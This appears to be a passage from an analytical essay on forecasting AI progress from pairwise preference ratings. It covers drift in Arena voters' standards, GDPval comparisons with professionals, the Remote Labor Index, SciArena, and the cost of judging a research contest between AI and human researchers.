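| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompts' language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
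| Easy English prompts in one-question chats | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The check on answer length is meant to catch changes to a model's hidden instructions, which a company can make without renaming the model and which would often make its answers longer or shorter. The check on the voting page covers all 56 edits to its code during the study. The rise was positive in all 28 versions of the main analysis and statistically significant in 27. The exception, which used only prompts that recur often on the site, gave a similar figure, 1.61, but from too few votes to be sure.

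Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The researchers identified voters by network address, so "the same voter" may be several people in one office. Only 1,292 addresses judged the same pair more than a month apart. The records contain no prompt text, so the researchers could not confirm that people asked the same questions. But an unmeasured change in the prompts would have to matter far more than the measured ones to explain the whole rise.

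The reason voters became harsher is less clear. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next. Over the whole period, their standards rose along with the quality of the models on the site. But that quality rose almost linearly with time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

The cause of the rise in "both are bad" votes makes little difference to the ideal model's lead. In the fourteen long-running pairs, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. With ties at 19%, that rise increases the ideal model's lead over an average opponent from about 168 points to about 215, so the target moves 47 points further away although no model has changed. This is an approximation because it treats all the opponents as equally strong. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones on average, so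 the target moved away by roughly 9 points a month.

Across the whole site, the ideal model retreated about as fast as the actual models improved. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. If ties stayed at 19%, the ideal model's lead over that month's average model grew from 193 to 200 points, while the average model gained 245 points. A forecaster tracking this gap would have concluded that AI was making no progress toward the ideal model.

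Almost all the evidence that preferences between models stayed stable comes from 2024. The data for that year rule out a change of more than about 2 percentage points in the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner. In the first months of the study, that share fell to 9.4 points below its starting level, but Arena had few votes and few models then.

### Using unchanged models to remove the drift

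Chen and colleagues propose correcting for harsher voters by subtracting the rise in rejections among pairs of other unchanged models. Suppose voters rejected both answers in 16% of one model's battles in January and 24% in June, while rejections among the other pairs rose by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from June's figure gives 17%, so the model's answers have hardly become less acceptable by January's standards.

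Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift only from pairs that did not include the model they were correcting, because using a model's own votes to set its correction would be circular. Across 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each, the correction removed most of the average rise in rejections. Before the correction, 17 of the models appeared to have become significantly worse. Afterwards, three still had a significant rise in rejections, and one had a significant fall.

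Applying this to the ideal model would undo most of the false rise from 168 to 215 points. A forecaster could then compare the gap across months.

The corrected gap still has no meaning for research. Even a corrected share of 0% would mean only that voters with January's standards never reject both answers to the prompts people type into Arena. January is also an arbitrary reference month. Voters in August 2024 were harder to please, so using August instead would give a later date for the same milestone.

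The method is also limited in practice because unchanged models still receive new prompts. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest saving some prompts with their answers and showing them to voters again later. They also propose asking voters in every battle both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Arena has instead moved away from measuring acceptability, since its converted one-model chats produce no "both are bad" votes to correct.

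The drift is not always an error. Chen and colleagues point out that if people now need more from AI, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that. Such a measure would suit someone deciding which chatbot to offer customers, but someone extending a trend would want standards that stay fixed.

### What chess ratings had

In chess, the world champion's rating could mark the milestone because people and programs played rated games against each other. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil recalls a forecast from a book written in the late 1980s. Programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players hardly improved, so the forecast was that programs would catch up with them in 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

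A forecast made before there was a trend to extend was much less accurate. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

Kurzweil's forecast was within about a year, partly by luck. At 45 points a year, a program two years short of the champion is 90 points behind and has an expected score of 37% per game, so it could occasionally win a six-game match. A rating trend could therefore narrow the date only to within a few years.

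The forecast also didn't require anyone to work out how skill at chess translates into some other ability, because chess ratings predict chess results and beating the champion is a chess result. No research forecast has this advantage.

Arena could copy part of this by having people write some of the answers in its battles. The scale would then be anchored at the rating where voters like a model's answers as much as a person's. But that anchor would be for everyday chat, and a forecaster would still have to guess how far above or below that rating research becomes automated. Comparisons with people are more useful for this forecast when the tasks are closer to research.

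### Professionals as opponents

OpenAI built such a contest for office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work and produced a finished file for each, such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

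For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's file with the human's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, far longer than most people would spend on an Arena vote. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best: graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

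This scale has a meaningful point at parity, where graders prefer the model's work as often as the professional's. The percentage that marks parity depends on how many comparisons are ties and whether the score includes them. According to *Epoch AI*, the public leaderboard gives both wins alone and wins plus ties. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a model at parity wins 45% and wins or ties 55%. So Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6%, which counts ties, was slightly further below parity than it was below 50%.

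With parity as the milestone, forecasters can extrapolate the trend to a date. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. At that rate, about 1.8 points a month, the figure would reach 50% around February 2026.

The real figure rose faster than the line. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. Even if that number includes ties, the model was past parity unless more than 40% of the comparisons were ties. The line predicted parity only a few months too late, though it badly underestimated how far past parity the next models would go. That is a respectable result for two data points. Arena's text ratings have no equivalent of parity to forecast.

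### What parity on GDPval leaves out

Parity applies to the average of a particular set of tasks, and results vary widely within that set. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on presentations but only 14% on plain text. The occupations also differ by file type, so the format may not be the cause. Either way, a different mix of tasks would have given a different date for parity.

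Presentation influences experts as well as Arena's voters. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its files for layout errors and avoid wordiness, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The better layout is useful to a client, but it doesn't mean the model got better at law or engineering.

Two expert graders also gave the same verdict in only 71% of cases. On the simple assumption that each grader independently picks the better file with the same probability, this agreement rate implies a probability of about 82%. An AI model that did better work than the professional on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons, and further improvement would hardly raise its win rate, even though the scale runs to 100%.

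Two other findings matter more for forecasting research automation. The models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse with prompts cut to 42% of their original length, which left out hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. People often have to work these things out for themselves in their jobs, and researchers have to do so more than most.

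The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Scale Labs explains that reviewers compare the AI's work with a paid professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the best agent in the first results had a rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was at most 2.1%, compared with 39% on GDPval.

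Longer projects are probably one reason. Half of the freelance projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, while half of the 220 GDPval tasks took 5 hours or less. The freelance projects also include more visual and audio work. By mid-2026, the best automation rate had risen to 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

The same index has Elo ratings, for which reviewers compare the work of two AI agents and use the professional's version as a reference for quality. The human baseline is 1,000, and the best agent in the first results scored about 510. On the usual Elo scale, that gap corresponds to an expected score of 6% against the professional. The developers publish the automation rate separately because the two numbers measure different things. An agent can gain hundreds of rating points because its failed work is less bad than its rivals',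 while the share of its work that a client would accept hardly changes.

### From winning comparisons to replacing the work

Even a high win rate doesn't translate directly into labor saved, because someone usually has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert would need to try the AI once, review its work, and redo the task if the work was not good enough:

time = AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task by hand

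Here w is the model's win rate, which was 39% for GPT-5. A task took professionals 404 minutes on average, a review took 109, and GPT-5 needed about 4. With these figures, the total is about 360 minutes instead of 404, so the expert becomes 1.12 times as fast.

If the win rate w rose to 100%, the expert would be about 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that engineers will be 20 times as fast when AI can replace them. Office tasks differ from AI research, and the formula understates the speedup from AI because it ignores the time people spend reviewing each other. But it still shows that a win rate alone can't establish whether people are needed, because they are needed as long as the work has to be checked and another AI can't check it.

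Every loss also counts the same in a comparison, however serious the error. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, roughly 2% of all its work was catastrophic. In a 50-step research project where each step depends on the one before, an independent 2% risk at every step would give a 64% chance of at least one such error.

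AI could also replace researchers before it matches them. An AI that beats a researcher on only 30% of problems can make ten attempts at each one. If the attempts were independent, at least one would win 97% of the time. The true figure would be lower because the AI's attempts tend to share the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognize the winning attempt, which is easy when the goal is to make code run faster but hard when it is to choose a promising research question. The win rate an AI needs to replace researchers therefore depends on how easily people or other AIs can check its results.

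### A contest for research

A research version of GDPval would need human researchers to compete with the AI on the same problems, with the same computing power. The projects would have to last weeks or months, because the steps that GDPval leaves out, such as finding a question and abandoning a bad approach, take that long. Judges would need to rerun experiments and inspect code, since a convincing write-up can hide a wrong result.

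Judging the projects would take a great deal of expert time. Reviewing a GDPval task took about 27% as long as doing it. If that held for research, judging one three-month project of 500 hours would take 135 hours. GDPval used nine comparisons for each of its 220 tasks, and the same design would require about 267,000 hours of expert judging per model, or more than 130 years of full-time work. Most of the models would be obsolete before the results were ready. A practical version would need either far fewer projects, which would make its ratings less certain, or automatic checks, which would limit it to research with measurable results.

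RE-Bench already compares AI with human experts on research engineering, but it uses problems with automatic scores. Pairwise judging would be most valuable for work without such scores, where experts are also most likely to disagree.

Someone would then have to show that an AI that wins the contest can also do the researchers' work. One way would be to have some research teams rely on the AI for a year while similar teams kept their staff, and then compare what they achieved. Without such a test, parity would mean only that judges like the AI's projects as much as the researchers'. That falls short of the definitions of automated research that developers use, such as replacing all of a company's research staff.

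*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing system. Researchers submit questions about scientific literature, and two AI models answer each one using the same set of retrieved papers. The researchers then vote between the two answers, as on Arena, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into ratings. By January 2026 the site had 20,832 votes and 47 models.

These voters are better judges than the general public. In a check of 400 questions, a second expert from a related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. Length helped answers less than it does on Arena (a weight of 0.141 compared with about 0.25). Voters also favored citations that supported the claims next to them and marked down those that didn't, whereas on a general search site answers won votes just for having citations.

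The site rates only AI models, so its ratings have no human anchor. In January 2026, OpenAI's o3 led with 1,151, but no rating on the scale corresponds to a researcher's own answer. Most questions are about explaining concepts, the state of a field, or its open problems. Answering them is part of research, but the site doesn't involve designing or running experiments.

The models' ranking is also a poor guide to research engineering. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored above the level of human experts on RE-Bench, was rated 65 points below o3, which was released seven months earlier. Gemini 3 Pro had only 215 battles, so chance could explain much of that gap.

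Applying endolith's rule to these votes shows again why it can't supply an anchor. Voters called 1,746 ties and rejected both answers 587 times, so the rule puts the ideal model 89 points above an average opponent. For Arena's votes from 2023 and 2024, the lead is about 180 points. If both figures were right, AI would be much closer to perfection at explaining scientific literature than at everyday chat. Newer models and the papers supplied with each question probably explain part of the difference, but researchers may also press "both are bad" less readily than the public does.

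Zhao and colleagues also tested whether AI could replace the human judges, which would make a larger contest affordable. The best AI judge, o3, picked the same winner as the researcher in 65.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but anyone running a contest with AI judges would first have to show that the judges can recognize good research.

Other tests supply some of what crowdsourced ratings lack. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses pairwise grading in AA-Briefcase, which gives AI agents business projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. The firm also lists a physics test in which agents review the literature, run simulations and submit a manuscript, but it does not describe that test as pairwise.

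Artificial Analysis' ratings for GDPval's tasks show that even a human anchor can be temporary. In June, it re-based those ratings on human work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, it changed the scale again so that ratings would move less when new models joined. By late November, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had fixed the scale by giving one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, giving it an expected score of 82% against DeepSeek's model. A reader would need a separate comparison between one of these models and human work to learn how either compares with a professional.

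Replacing the human baseline makes sense once models beat professionals almost every time, because further comparisons with people then reveal little about which model is better. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest using stronger AI models as the baseline in future. A forecaster could keep the human anchor by measuring the gap between the last human baseline and the first AI one, then adding the gaps between later baselines. Each step would depend on the judges and tasks staying comparable.
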